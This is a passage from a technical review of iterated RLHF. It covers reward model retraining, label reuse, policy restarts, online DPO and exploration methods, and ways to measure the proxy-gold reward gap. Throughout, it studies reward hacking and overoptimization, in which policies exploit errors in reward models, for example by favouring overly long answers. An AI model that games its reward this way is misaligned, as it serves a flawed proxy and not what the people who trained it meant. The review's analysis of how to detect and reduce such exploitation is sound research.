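Results from Meta's character-chat project also favour keeping old labels. Nie and colleagues conclude from them that each batch contains fairly distinct preference patterns, and if so, new labels can't replace old ones. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, which works without new human labels, tested leaving out either the old or the new comparisons. A reward model trained only on the older pairs kept its accuracy, but the policy scored 6.3 points lower on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval and 3.5 lower on another, ArenaHard. Training only on new comparisons between successive policies made the reward model slightly worse but hurt the policy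 less.

Old labels become harmful when the instructions to labellers change. Meta revised its guidelines to reduce emojis after version 12, and any earlier labels that rewarded emojis would have worked against the revision. Teams that change their instructions should relabel the affected pairs or leave them out.

### What keeping everything costs

A million comparisons at 5 kilobytes each take only 5 gigabytes to store. The main burden is the repeated training, as in Asghari and colleagues' periodic arm. With equal batches, training on all labels so far for k rounds takes (k + 1)/2 times as much reward model training as using only the latest labels. The ratio is 2.5 for four rounds and 7.5 for 14, the number of batches Meta collected for Llama 2.

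Even so, retraining the reward model can take much less compute in total than training the policy. In Wolf and colleagues' setup, with batches of 32 pairs, the reward model needed about 160 updates in the first round and 625 in the fourth, while the policy trained for 6,000 steps in every round. Retraining takes a larger share of the compute for a team with millions of labels and a reward model as large as its policy.

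A less obvious problem with keeping old data is that it dilutes the new. By the tenth round, only a tenth of the training data comes from the current policy. A large reward model can fit all of it, but a small one will fit the older majority at the expense of the newest labels. Giving the newest labels extra weight is a simple remedy. If the dataset has to shrink, it makes sense to keep all the new labels and sample from the old ones.

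### Where the reward model starts

A new reward model can start from the original pretrained language model with a new scoring layer, or from the previous round's reward model. Starting from the previous one looks efficient because it has already learned most of what the labels contain.

Experiments on other neural networks are a reason for caution. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) reports that networks that continued training from earlier weights when new data arrived did worse on unseen examples than networks trained on the same data from new random weights. Both fitted their training data equally well, so training accuracy did not reveal the difference.

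Partial resets can often close the gap without a full restart. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) trained networks on half of a dataset for 100 epochs (passes through the data), then on all of it for another 100. Resetting the last layer before the second stage worked well, as did shrinking the weights and adding a little noise. With VGG-16, an image classification network, these resets occasionally beat training from scratch.

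Neither result involves reward models, which start from a pretrained language model rather than random weights, so the penalty for continuing to train the old one may be smaller. But continuing saves little when reward model training is a small part of the total compute. A continued model may also keep some of the old model's errors, which the policy has spent a whole round learning to exploit. Starting fresh from the same pretrained model won't remove errors that come from pretraining, though, as Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments showed.

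*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) studies control tasks where a person has already written a reward formula, and it corrects that formula instead of replacing it. Each round, the method fits a correction to all the preferences collected so far and adds it to the formula's score. The training objective pushes the correction towards zero wherever the formula already ranked two behaviours correctly. Where the formula was wrong, the objective favours lowering the score of the worse behaviour over raising the score of the better one. This suits exploits, which the formula usually scores too highly, and limits how much a small batch of labels can distort the rest of the reward. A team could try the same with a frozen reward model and a small correction network, though the paper doesn't test this on language models.

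### Combining reward models from different rounds

After four rounds, a team has four reward models. It could train the policy against the newest model's score, the average of all four scores, or the lowest of the four (worst-case optimization). It could also average the models' weights to make a single model. Combining the models is a way to keep what the earlier ones learned without training on the old labels again.

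The answer-length example shows how much the choice can matter. The table compares the first reward model with the one trained only on the second round's labels, with their scores aligned so that both give a 200-word answer 1 point.

| Answer length | People's score | First model | Second model | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 200 words | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
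| 320 words | 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 600 words | −1 | 5 | −1 | 2 | −1 |

The average still rises with length because the first model's error is larger than the second model's correction, so the policy would keep writing 600-word answers. The lowest score correctly peaks at 200 words, but it underrates the 320-word answer and, in general, any real improvement that one old model scores too low. The result also depends on how the models' zero points are aligned.

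With 70-million-parameter reward models, Wolf and colleagues found little difference between the methods. Averaging the scores gave no significant gain over using the newest model alone, and averaging the weights helped only at moderate distances from the starting model. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and worst-case optimization both improved substantially, and by the fourth round they came close to a single reward model trained on all the labels.

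Combining reward models only comes close to matching the simpler method, so the benefit is modest. Combining their scores also requires running every reward model on every output during policy training, so the compute needed grows with each round. Averaging the models' weights avoids this. Combining models therefore makes most sense for a team that still has its old reward models but has lost the right to use the old labels or lacks the resources to train on them again.

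### Where the policy starts

The policy's starting point affects the result because real training stops long before it reaches the best policy for the reward model. In theory, the starting point does not matter. The online procedure that Chen and colleagues analyse fully solves the policy-training problem at each step, and the best policy for a given reward model is the same wherever training starts.

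Wolf and colleagues compared three starting points. One was the SFT model, as in Anthropic's 2022 work. Another was the policy from the end of the previous round. The third was a blend of weights:

new start = (1 − η) × last round's start + η × last round's end

With η = 0.5, for example, the second round would begin halfway between the SFT model and the first round's policy.

Restarting the policy from the SFT model was the most robust approach. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Policies that restarted from the SFT model and used the same kind of sampled labels improved every round, so the labels can't explain the failure.

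Wolf and colleagues blame a collapse in the variety of the policy's outputs. A better reward model isn't enough to fix such a policy, because reinforcement learning can only reward outputs that the policy produces. If a policy gives the same bad answer 999 times in 1,000, a corrected reward model will rarely have a better one to score highly.

Blending did better. The average gold reward rose steadily, and rose more with the larger reward model, but after four rounds it was still below the level reached by restarting. Runs that had badly overoptimized did not recover. Wolf and colleagues think blending might catch up given more rounds, and they stress early stopping when the policy isn't restarted.

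These results don't necessarily conflict with Ackermann and colleagues' finding, described in the previous section, that measuring the KL penalty from the previous round's policy helps. The blended policies' penalty was also measured from each round's new starting point, but its weight of 0.0001 was too small to keep them near any reference model. A heavier penalty might make it safer to continue from the previous policy, but no published comparison has varied both the starting point and the penalty weight.

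Restarting has its own drawback, because each round has to relearn the gains of the last one. Nie and colleagues partly avoid this by passing some of the old policy's strengths to the new one through training data rather than weights. Each new version starts again from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and goes through supervised fine-tuning on a refreshed set of examples. To build part of that set, recent models write several replies to new user prompts, and the highest-scoring reply is added if it passes a threshold.

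This can also carry exploits forward, since a reward model picks the replies. Nie and colleagues therefore compare the length, formatting, emoji use and other features of accepted and rejected replies to find patterns that influence selection too strongly.

### Reward models that can't train a new policy

Restarting the policy is a harder test of a reward model than continuing to train the existing one. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) were the first to study this problem systematically, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using simulated robots and grid worlds. They trained a policy and a reward model together in rounds, froze the reward model, and used it to train a new policy from random weights. Earlier work on Atari games had included a similar test, but only briefly.

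In one task, a simulated robot called HalfCheetah learned to run. Each training run used 2,000 simulated comparisons over 50 rounds, but the amount of policy training between rounds ranged from 20,000 to 160,000 steps. More training between rounds improved the policies trained alongside the reward model, but the resulting reward models were worse for training new policies.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the labels were the cause. With long training between rounds, nearly all the labelled clips showed a robot that already ran well. The reward model learned to distinguish good running from slightly better running, but little about how a poor runner should improve. A new policy starts out running poorly, so the reward model guided it poorly.

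In a grid world experiment by McKinney and colleagues, the agent earned reward for staying in one half of a room. The original policy seldom visited the other half, so few labels covered it, and single reward models gave some of its cells falsely high scores. Many new policies headed for those cells. When the researchers averaged five reward models, each trained on a different resample of the labels, every new policy did at least as well as the original one. Averaging made almost no difference to the original policy, so testing only that policy would not have shown the benefit.

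These tasks had simple reward functions, and in a second grid world extra policy training didn't cause the failure. McKinney and colleagues say it is unclear whether the same mechanism operates in complex tasks. Restarting is also less disruptive for a language model, because it returns the policy to the SFT model, which already writes competent answers.

A restarted policy begins again from the SFT model, so the reward model has to be accurate on the outputs the policy produces throughout training. The first round's labels cover the early outputs, and later rounds' labels cover the rest. If a team restarts the policy and also discards old labels, the reward model is trained mainly on outputs like those from late in training. This combination worked tolerably in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, but it is a poor one to rely on.

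### Why online training can do without restarts

Asghari and colleagues' online arm did well without restarting either model. Its policy moves less far against one reward model, taking two updates before the reward model changes, whereas Wolf and colleagues' failed policies took 6,000 steps. If the online policy starts to exploit an error in the reward model, labels on the affected outputs arrive in the next batch, while most of its outputs are still normal. It rarely needs a restart because it seldom has to recover from a large mistake.

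The reward model's task is also easier, because it only has to be accurate on outputs like those of the current policy. In the online arm it trains on each label only once, so it may become less accurate on outputs from early in training. That does no harm as long as the policy doesn't return to producing such outputs, but McKinney and colleagues' results suggest it could matter if the team later uses the reward model to train a different policy. A team that plans to change its base model should keep all the labels and the outputs they refer to, and train a new reward model on them.

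Continuing to train the current policy is therefore reasonable when labels come back within a few policy updates and the team saves earlier versions in case of a collapse. Restarting is safer when rounds last days or weeks. For rounds of intermediate length, a team can blend the weights or continue from a version saved before quality fell.

### A default and the signs that it is failing

For training in rounds, the evidence supports these choices:

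1. Train the reward model on every label so far, apart from those that contradict current guidelines.
2. Start it from the original pretrained weights with a new scoring layer.
3. Train the policy against this one reward model.
4. Restart the policy from the SFT model, and refresh the SFT examples if restarting loses too much progress.
5. Save versions of the policy during each round and collect some labels on the intermediate ones.

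The last step is an inference from McKinney and colleagues' work. Wolf and colleagues sampled only from the final policy of each round. The other choices rest mostly on their simulation with a very small policy, so they are a starting point for a team with a large model.

If the default stops working, the first sign may be that the reward model becomes less accurate on held-out pairs from earlier rounds as new labels come in. This happens either because the labels contradict each other or because the reward model is too small to fit them all. Training a larger reward model on the same labels shows which. If accuracy on the old pairs recovers, the original model was too small. If it doesn't, someone should read the old pairs that the larger model now gets wrong.

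Another sign is that people prefer outputs from the previous round's policy to those from the restarted one. The reward model may not work well for training a policy from the SFT model. To check, developers can briefly continue training the previous policy against the new reward model, with early stopping. If that policy improves while the restarted one doesn't, the reward model is probably accurate only near recent outputs, and the next labels should go to outputs from the SFT model and from early in training. If neither improves, changing the starting point is unlikely to help.

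Results can also vary between runs with identical settings. Wolf and colleagues saw some seeds collapse while others improved, so a team that trains each policy only once might discard a sound method or keep one that did well by chance. Doing two or three short runs with different seeds before a full-length run is a precaution that takes little compute.

A team that continues training its existing policy should also monitor how varied the outputs are. If independently sampled answers to the same prompt become nearly identical, the team should go back to an earlier version of the policy or to the SFT model before collecting the next batch.

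## Updating the policy directly from fresh preferences

A team that trains without a reward model can skip most of the decisions in the previous section. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in 2023 for a fixed set of labels, and other researchers soon adapted it to labels on fresh samples.

### How DPO removes the reward model

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, set out the derivation in a few lines. It starts from the formula given earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty:

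π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ · D(y) + λ log Z(x), with D(y) = log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

Every policy therefore implies a reward. The more training has raised an output's probability, the higher its implied reward.

The term λ log Z(x) is the same for both outputs in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. If a labeller prefers A to B, the loss is

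−log [1 / (1 + e^(−λ(D(A) − D(B))))]

This is the usual reward model loss with λD in place of the reward. D depends only on the policy and a frozen copy of the reference model, so lowering the loss trains the policy directly.

### The implied reward goes stale too

Like a separate reward model's score, the implied reward is an extrapolation for outputs unlike the labelled ones.

Offline DPO can also move the policy away from the labelled outputs without the loss showing it. Suppose λ is 1 and the starting model gives outputs A and B a probability of 1% each. After training, A has 0.4% and B has 0.1%. D(A) − D(B) is log 4, so the implied probability that people prefer A has risen from 50% to 80% and the loss has fallen. But both outputs have become less likely, and the lost 1.5 percentage points have gone to outputs that nobody labelled.

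Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, measured this effect with a method closely related to DPO. The preferred outputs in their labelled pairs became less likely in every experiment, and dropped most in offline training. They note that the size of the drop depends on the dataset.

They also used the policies to judge their own outputs, counting the output with the higher D as the preferred one. No policy did significantly better than chance, even those trained on fresh samples throughout. A team using DPO therefore shouldn't rely on the implied reward for the accuracy checks it would run on a reward model.

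### The online version

Online DPO repeats four steps:

1. The current policy writes two or more outputs for each prompt in a small batch.
2. A labeller picks the better output in each pair.
3. The policy takes a gradient step on the DPO loss for those pairs.
4. The updated policy writes the outputs for the next batch.

Suppose the policy in the answer-length example has already learned to favour long answers. With λ at 1, D is 3 for one 600-word answer and −1 for a 200-word one. The implied reward difference is 4 points, which gives a predicted probability of only 1.8% that people will choose the short answer. If the labeller chooses the short answer, the loss is −log 0.018 ≈ 4.0, compared with 0.02 for the long answer.

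The gradient for this label has the same form as Asghari and colleagues' reward model update, with λ log π in place of the reward:

λ(1 − p) × (∇log π(short) − ∇log π(long))

Here p is the 1.8%, so the correction is almost as large as it can be. After many such labels, D might be 1 for the short answer and −1 for the long one. Those values imply that people choose the short answer 88% of the time, which is the true figure, so further labels would not push the policy either way on average.

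Iterative DPO labels a large batch of outputs from each policy and trains on the whole batch before sampling again. The reference model π₀ can stay fixed or be replaced each round with the previous round's policy. If it is replaced and the implied reward doesn't change, k rounds with penalty λ produce the same policy as one round with penalty λ/k, assuming each round finds the best policy. For example, three rounds at 0.1 would act like one at about 0.033. A team that moves the reference model may therefore need a heavier penalty.

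### Early recipes

Xiong and colleagues studied iterative DPO in 2023 and 2024. Their guarantees require a starting model that already gives reasonable probability to good answers. In 2024, Shangmin Guo and colleagues proposed online AI feedback, in which a language model labels pairs of responses from the current policy and DPO updates the policy on those labels.

The best-known open recipe from that period is *RLHF Workflow* (2024), which shares some authors with the earlier iterative DPO study. The team thought that collecting human labels during training was usually infeasible for open-source projects, so they trained a preference model on diverse public datasets and used it as the labeller. For each prompt, the policy generated eight outputs, and the best and worst formed the training pair.

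In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) reran this pipeline with the same 8-billion-parameter starting model, prompts and preference model, but with only two outputs per prompt. They used 20,000 new prompts per round and kept the reference model fixed. The table gives their results on the chat benchmarks AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are corrected for answer length.

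| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 23.3 | 19.2 | 77.8 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 23.7 | 20.1 | 72.1 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
| Final *RLHF Workflow* model | 31.7 | 23.1 | 78.6 |
| Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct | 32.6 | 20.7 | 75.6 |

Most of the gain came in round 1, when the policy trained on the starting model's own outputs. The next two rounds raised scores by 4.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 5.7 on Arena-Hard, but they also added 40,000 new prompts, and performance on mathematics got worse. Xie and colleagues warn that repeating a run with a different random seed can change the chat scores by 3 to 4 points. The table is therefore good evidence that DPO on a policy's own outputs works, but weaker evidence that repeating it helps.

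Results for Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model that Cen and colleagues compare with their own method, show a similar pattern. One round of DPO on existing labels raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 8.0 to 15.4. Three further rounds on new samples, labelled by a small ranking model, raised it to 20.5, 22.1 and 22.2. The first of those three rounds also added new prompts, so the 5-point gain can't be credited to fresh samples alone.

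### Why sampling from the current policy helps

Tang and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison at Google DeepMind, in which "online" referred to where the outputs came from. An 11-billion-parameter gold model first relabelled an existing set of pairs. The offline method trained the policy on those pairs. The online method used them to train a proxy preference model, which then labelled pairs written by the current policy. The gold model added no new labels during training, so both methods had the same information about preferences.

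The policies and the proxy models had 770 million parameters. The loss was IPO, a variant of DPO that pulls D(A) − D(B) towards a fixed target instead of rewarding ever larger differences. Tang and colleagues plotted each policy's win rate against its KL divergence from the starting model on four datasets, covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. Both methods overoptimized. The online method generally did better at the same KL, and its peak was higher on all four datasets, though only slightly on harmlessness and general chat. Poor tuning of the offline method is unlikely to explain the gap, because they tried several learning rates, penalty weights and training lengths for it and only one configuration for the online method.

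They then tested five explanations for the gap.

The online method might do better simply because it sees a wider variety of text. To test this, researchers saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them offline. Except on general chat, the new policy did little better than ordinary offline training, even though it saw the same data as the online run. Performance held up when the pairs were shuffled slightly and fell only when the order was badly scrambled, so labels that arrive a little late should do little harm.

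Another possible explanation was the low quality of outputs in the original pairs. To test this, Tang and colleagues used the final online policy, which was very good, to generate both outputs in every pair, and labelled the pairs with the gold model. An offline policy trained from the starting model on these pairs improved only slightly and remained far worse than the policy that had generated them.

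The proxy preference model was better than the offline policy at telling good outputs from bad, but offline policies that classified the labelled pairs more accurately didn't write better outputs. Policies trained online wrote the best outputs even though they classified fewer than half of those pairs correctly.

Replacing IPO with supervised training on the better output of each pair still left a gap between online and offline training on most datasets. But with this loss, the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so variety in the data may matter more for losses that don't lower the probability of any output. The gap narrowed only slowly as policy size increased to 3 billion and 11 billion parameters.

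Performance did depend on how close the labelled outputs were to the policy being trained. In a final experiment, Tang and colleagues built offline datasets from policies saved at different stages of training. Pairing outputs from the starting model with outputs from step 800 worked much better than pairing outputs from steps 800 and 4,000. The original dataset, whose outputs resembled the starting model's, was also hard to beat.

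This result changes the advice for restarting when a team uses DPO. A restarted policy can still use a reward model trained on labels from late in training, because the reward model scores whatever the policy writes along the way. DPO has no separate reward model and learns only from the text in the labelled pairs. A team that restarts from the SFT model and runs DPO only on the last policy's outputs is repeating the experiment that failed. It should either continue from the policy that wrote the pairs or also train on the earlier rounds' pairs, in order.

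### Adding exploration to the objective

Fresh samples don't help if the policy never writes the good answer. Xie and colleagues prove this for online DPO with a prompt that has only two possible answers, where the starting model rarely writes the better one. With some constant probability, every policy remains at least an eighth of a point below the best for up to

½ · e^(1/(8λ))

rounds of one label each. At λ = 0.02 that is about 260 rounds, and at 0.01 it is about 134,000. The proof describes a worst case, but penalties this light are common in RLHF.

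Their remedy, Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), changes two things. Each labelled pair has one output from the current policy and one from the reference model. The policy then minimizes the DPO loss on all the labels so far plus an extra term:

α × the sum of log π(y) over the reference model's outputs in those pairs

where α sets the strength of exploration. Minimizing this term makes the reference model's outputs less likely, so the policy has to put its probability elsewhere.

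The term is a form of optimism about outputs the policy hasn't tried. In the DPO derivation, λ log Z(x) is the highest reward, after the KL penalty, that any policy could earn on the prompt, and it equals r(y) − λD(y) for every output y. Suppose λ is 1 and an ordinary answer has a reward of 0. If the policy lowers D for that answer to −2, the implied best achievable value becomes 2. The policy therefore moves towards other answers, which labellers then judge. The new labels either show that these answers are better or, if they are worse, correct the implied reward.

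Cen and colleagues derive nearly the same term by starting from a reward model. Their method, value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO), fits a reward to the labels and adds a bonus for rewards under which some policy could score very highly. Because a reward's zero point is arbitrary, they require the reward to average zero on outputs from a chosen "calibration" policy. This constraint turns the bonus into a penalty on the probability of the calibration policy's outputs and, as in DPO, removes the need for a separate reward model. Unlike XPO, VPO draws both outputs in each pair from the current policy.

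Teams that can't get new labels can reverse the sign of VPO's extra term, which then pulls the policy towards the calibration outputs and makes it pessimistic about unfamiliar ones. On multiple-choice science questions, ordinary DPO got much worse after about 1,000 training steps, while the pessimistic version kept its accuracy. However, multiple-choice questions offer few opportunities for the exploits that appear in open-ended writing.

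### What the guarantees assume

Xie and colleagues prove that the best policy XPO produces in T rounds falls short of the best possible one by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T. Halving the shortfall therefore takes about four times as many labels. The proof needs several assumptions:

- People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula.
- The set of policies the algorithm can choose from includes the best one under the KL penalty.
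- No policy in the set changes an output's probability by more than a fixed factor.
- A single distribution over outputs gives reasonable probability to everything that any of these policies is likely to write.
- The algorithm finds the exact minimum of its objective in every round.

The last assumption is the least realistic for a language model. Xie and colleagues expect the minimum to become harder to find as λ gets smaller, and XPO is designed for small λ. The algorithm also has to pick the best of all its policies at the end, which requires more labels for evaluation.

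The bound also contains the factor e^(2R), where R is the range of possible rewards. This factor is 7.4 for a range of 1 point and about 8.9 million for 8 points. Xie and colleagues say that every earlier guarantee based on the Bradley–Terry formula has a similar exponential factor. The factor arises because lopsided comparisons carry little information. XPO is exposed to this problem because it always compares against the reference model, as in Li and Yan's second example. The proof also allows other comparison models, including a random choice among all the policies so far, which would make later comparisons harder.

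For VPO, Cen and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the output. They prove that total regret grows in proportion to √T, multiplied by

e^(2B + B/λ)

where B limits the size of the weights. With B at 1, the factor is about 160,000 when λ is 0.1 and about 10⁴⁴ when λ is 0.01. The guarantee is therefore empty for light penalties, which is where exploration matters most. Xie and colleagues' bound has no such exponential dependence on 1/λ.

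### Whether exploration helps in practice

After three rounds in the same pipeline, XPO scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, while iterative DPO scored 27.3 and 24.9. Both gaps are smaller than the variation between random seeds. The GSM8K result is more encouraging, because XPO finished at 76.0, above the starting model, while iterative DPO finished slightly below it.

VPO's results are mixed too. On the Zephyr model, it scored 22.5 on AlpacaEval 2 after one round, compared with 20.5 for iterative DPO, but both scored 22.2 after three rounds. On summarization, Cen and colleagues used Guo and colleagues' setup, with a small PaLM 2 model as the policy and a larger one as the labeller. VPO's win rate against the starting model fluctuated more than online DPO's during training, then overtook it. The stronger of two exploration settings did better in direct comparisons.

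The drawback of exploration is clearer in a simulation with ten possible answers, averaged over 50 runs. VPO lost slightly more reward than a method without exploration in the first 100 rounds, but less in the long run. Teams that plan only three or four rounds may stop before exploration improves their results, although each of their rounds contains far more labels than a round in the simulation.

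Both language model experiments used preference labels from models. A policy that explores will sooner produce text unlike the labeller's training data, and a frozen labeller is most likely to be wrong about such text. Human labels on those outputs would correct the policy's errors, but a mistaken preference model would reward them. Neither paper tests this.

### Whether a separate reward model is still worth having

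Asghari and colleagues failed to match their online algorithm without a reward model, which is a reason to be cautious about direct methods. They cite four earlier papers that reported promising results from direct updates, but they don't describe which versions of direct updating they tried or how long they spent tuning them, so other researchers can't check the result.

The design of their algorithm may partly explain the difference. For every label, their policy learns from about four pairs of outputs, only one of which the simulated labeller has judged, while online DPO learns from one pair. A reward model can therefore train the policy on many more of its outputs when labels are scarce, though it may also spread its own errors.

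In Tang and colleagues' measurements, reward models were also more accurate than policies at classifying preferences. Their proxy preference models were right on 70–90% of the training pairs, while offline policies of the same size, used as classifiers, peaked at around 70%. The proxy models were also clearly more accurate on outputs that the online policy generated during training, although their accuracy fell as the policy drifted. They suspect that learning preferences through the probabilities of whole outputs is harder than learning to return a single score.

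Direct methods make the most sense when labels are easy to get. If a model judge can label every pair of responses the policy generates, there is little benefit in using a reward model to extend a limited set of labels to more outputs. With a direct method, the team trains one model instead of two and has no reward model that can go out of date between refreshes.

However, several of the "direct" pipelines above contain a reward model. In *RLHF Workflow* and the Zephyr experiments, a preference model trained on older data provides the labels and stays frozen while the policy changes. Like any other reward model, it can go stale and be exploited. These experiments show that DPO works well for training a policy against such a model, but not that a team can do without one. Showing that would require comparing online DPO with reward-model training on the same fresh labels, with equal effort spent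 on tuning both.

*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) doesn't fill this gap, because it trains a small policy without any preference labels. The reward for an output is the log-probability that a separate language model assigns to it. Starting from a 1-billion-parameter OLMo SFT model, the policy won 44.0% of comparisons against a version trained with offline DPO. Gorbett and Shirazi describe this as matching DPO, but with 805 prompts the standard error is under 2 points, so the DPO model was better. The two were closer when each was compared with a third model, with the label-free policy winning 36.2% and the DPO model 37.6%, while the SFT model won 31.0%.

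Gorbett and Shirazi trained their DPO model on a fixed dataset, so the result doesn't apply to online DPO. Their verifier also stays fixed. They acknowledge that long training might make the policy imitate the verifier's style, but they didn't test this.

A separate reward model is safer for a team that pays people to label a few thousand pairs per round, because it gets more training out of each label. Direct updates suit teams with a cheap judge that keeps passing its agreement checks. Those teams can still train a reward model on the judge's labels, keep it out of policy training, and use it for the score and accuracy checks that the implied reward can't provide.

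## Measuring how much of the gap retraining closes

Every extra round needs new labels and another policy run, so developers want to know how much of the proxy–gold gap retraining removes. Comparing the latest policy with the first one doesn't isolate the effect of retraining, because the latest policy usually benefits from more labels and often from better training settings.

### A judge that didn't label the training data

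Ideally, the judge that measures the gold reward supplies none of the training labels. If the same people do both, a policy that learns to exploit their habits will also score well in the evaluation. Ziegler and colleagues used one company's contractors for both and called this "perilous". Their contractors preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones, and more votes from them would not have revealed the problem.

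OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes a partial remedy. Besides the roughly 40 contractors who did the main labelling, OpenAI hired a second group who produced no training data. Members of this group agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the training labellers. OpenAI also changed the instructions, so that labellers put helpfulness first during training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. However, the second group came from the same suppliers, so it may have had some of the same blind spots.

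The equivalent in a simulation would be a second gold model. Each simulation discussed below uses the same gold model to label and to judge, so it measures how well the reward model imitates its labeller and can't detect exploits of the labeller itself. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

### Plotting the gap

Researchers save the policy at regular intervals, score its outputs on held-out prompts with both the proxy and the gold model, and plot the two scores against KL divergence from the starting model, with a separate pair of curves for each round. Plotting against KL makes rounds comparable even if one policy moved faster than another, provided the training settings stay the same. Gao and colleagues point out that PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm they used, limits how far the policy moves in each update, which slows the growth of KL. A change in settings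 could therefore shift a curve even if the reward model stayed the same.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) measures agreement as well as KL. Every 50 training steps, it records how often the proxy and gold models agree on which of two outputs from the current policy is better. This doesn't require aligning the two models' zero points and scales, but it gives a pair the proxy misjudges by 5 points no more weight than one it misjudges by 0.1.

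Human judges choose between outputs instead of scoring them, so a team can compare predicted and actual win rates. Suppose the reward model predicts that people will prefer the new policy's output to the starting model's 90% of the time, but they prefer it 70% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, those rates correspond to advantages of 2.2 and 0.85 points, so the gap is about 1.35 points.

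A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a better policy. In the answer-length example, retraining closed 92% of the gap, from 6 points to 0.5. Of that 5.5-point drop, 3.6 points came from the proxy no longer overrating the answers and 1.9 from better answers. Stopping the first policy's training when it was writing 200-word answers would have given a gold reward of 1, slightly higher than after retraining. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), later rounds likewise reduced a bias but lost some of the improvement in win rate.

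Researchers should therefore report each round's highest gold reward as well as the gap. Outside a simulation, finding that peak takes extra human labels.

### The curves over four rounds

Wolf and colleagues plotted these curves for their four-round simulation with a 410-million-parameter policy. In the most robust design, each reward model trained on all the labels so far and each policy restarted from the SFT model. The gap between the proxy and gold curves narrowed in every round. The gold curve also rose, so later policies were better at a given KL. The gains shrank with each round, and for most designs they levelled off after about three rounds.

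The rounds differed most when the policy was far from the starting model. Beyond about 200 nats, the first round's gold score fell below zero, while the later rounds' scores stayed positive. A reward scale has no natural zero, so how steeply the first round's score fell matters more than whether it became negative. Some overoptimization remained after four rounds under every design.

Wolf and colleagues pooled the measurements from all their runs, grouped them by KL and averaged each group, which may affect the far end of the curves. Runs drift at different speeds, so the groups beyond 200 nats may contain measurements from only a few runs. The first round's collapse may therefore reflect the fastest-drifting policies more than a typical one.

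Four rounds are also too few to establish a plateau. In the calculation from Gao and colleagues' curve, k rounds covering a fixed distance d add βd·log k to the gold reward. The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. Three rounds provide 79% of the gain from four, which would look like levelling off even though the gains never stop. Telling this apart from a real ceiling would take more rounds.

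The formula also differs from Wolf and colleagues' best design in assuming that each round continues from where the last one stopped. Policies that did this performed worst in their experiments, but they trained far past the point where their gold reward peaked, whereas the formula's gains depend on short steps.

More rounds might not close the rest of the gap. Wolf and colleagues connect iterated RLHF to performative prediction, the study of models whose predictions change the data they later predict. In this theory, a reward model is stable if retraining it on outputs from the policy it trained produces the same reward model. Repeated retraining is guaranteed to reach a stable model under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in what the policy writes.

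Wolf and colleagues note that this condition generally fails in RLHF. With their KL penalty weight of 0.0001, raising one answer's reward by 0.001 multiplies the odds that the best policy picks it over the other answers by e^(0.001/0.0001) = e^10, or about 22,000. In practice, training stops well before reaching the best policy, but a tiny correction to the reward model can still lead the policy to new answers.

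### More labels or fresher ones

When the reward model is retrained on all the data collected so far, the fourth round uses 4,000 labelled pairs and the first uses 1,000. More labels reduce overoptimization even if they all describe the starting model's outputs, so some of the improvement may come from the larger dataset rather than from fresh samples.

The shape of the improvement can't show how much of it comes from fresh policy outputs and how much from additional labels. Stiennon and colleagues found that reward model accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of labels. If each round adds the same number of labels, round k has k times as many as the first. More data alone could therefore produce gains proportional to log k, the same pattern that Gao and colleagues' formula predicts for retraining.

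The size of the effect is also uncertain. Aouad and colleagues found that the best gold reward grows with √(log M) for M labels on one fixed model's outputs. This would imply a rise of about 10% between 1,000 and 4,000 labels, but it is only a rough guide because they used different models and a different gold judge.

The table shows the comparisons that could separate the two effects. Wolf and colleagues ran all but the last.

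| Comparison | Labels per reward model | Possible source of any difference |
|---|---|---|
| Round 4 with all labels against round 1 | 4,000 and 1,000 | More labels, fresher labels or both |
| Round 4 with only the latest labels against round 1 | 1,000 and 1,000 | Fresher labels |
| Round 4 with a sample from all rounds against round 1 | 1,000 and 1,000 | A share of fresher labels |
| Round 4 with all labels against round 4 with only the latest | 4,000 and 1,000 | Keeping the old labels |
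| Round 4 with all labels against one round of 4,000 labels | 4,000 and 4,000 | Collecting the labels in rounds |

In the comparisons with 1,000 labels on each side, the fourth-round policies kept positive gold scores beyond 200 nats, where the first round collapsed. Fresh labels therefore prevented the collapse without a larger training set. In the final round, the latest-only reward models' score distributions were also consistently close to the gold model's, as measured by maximum mean discrepancy. This evidence is somewhat weaker than the rest because Wolf and colleagues ran the latest-only design with four random seeds instead of eight.

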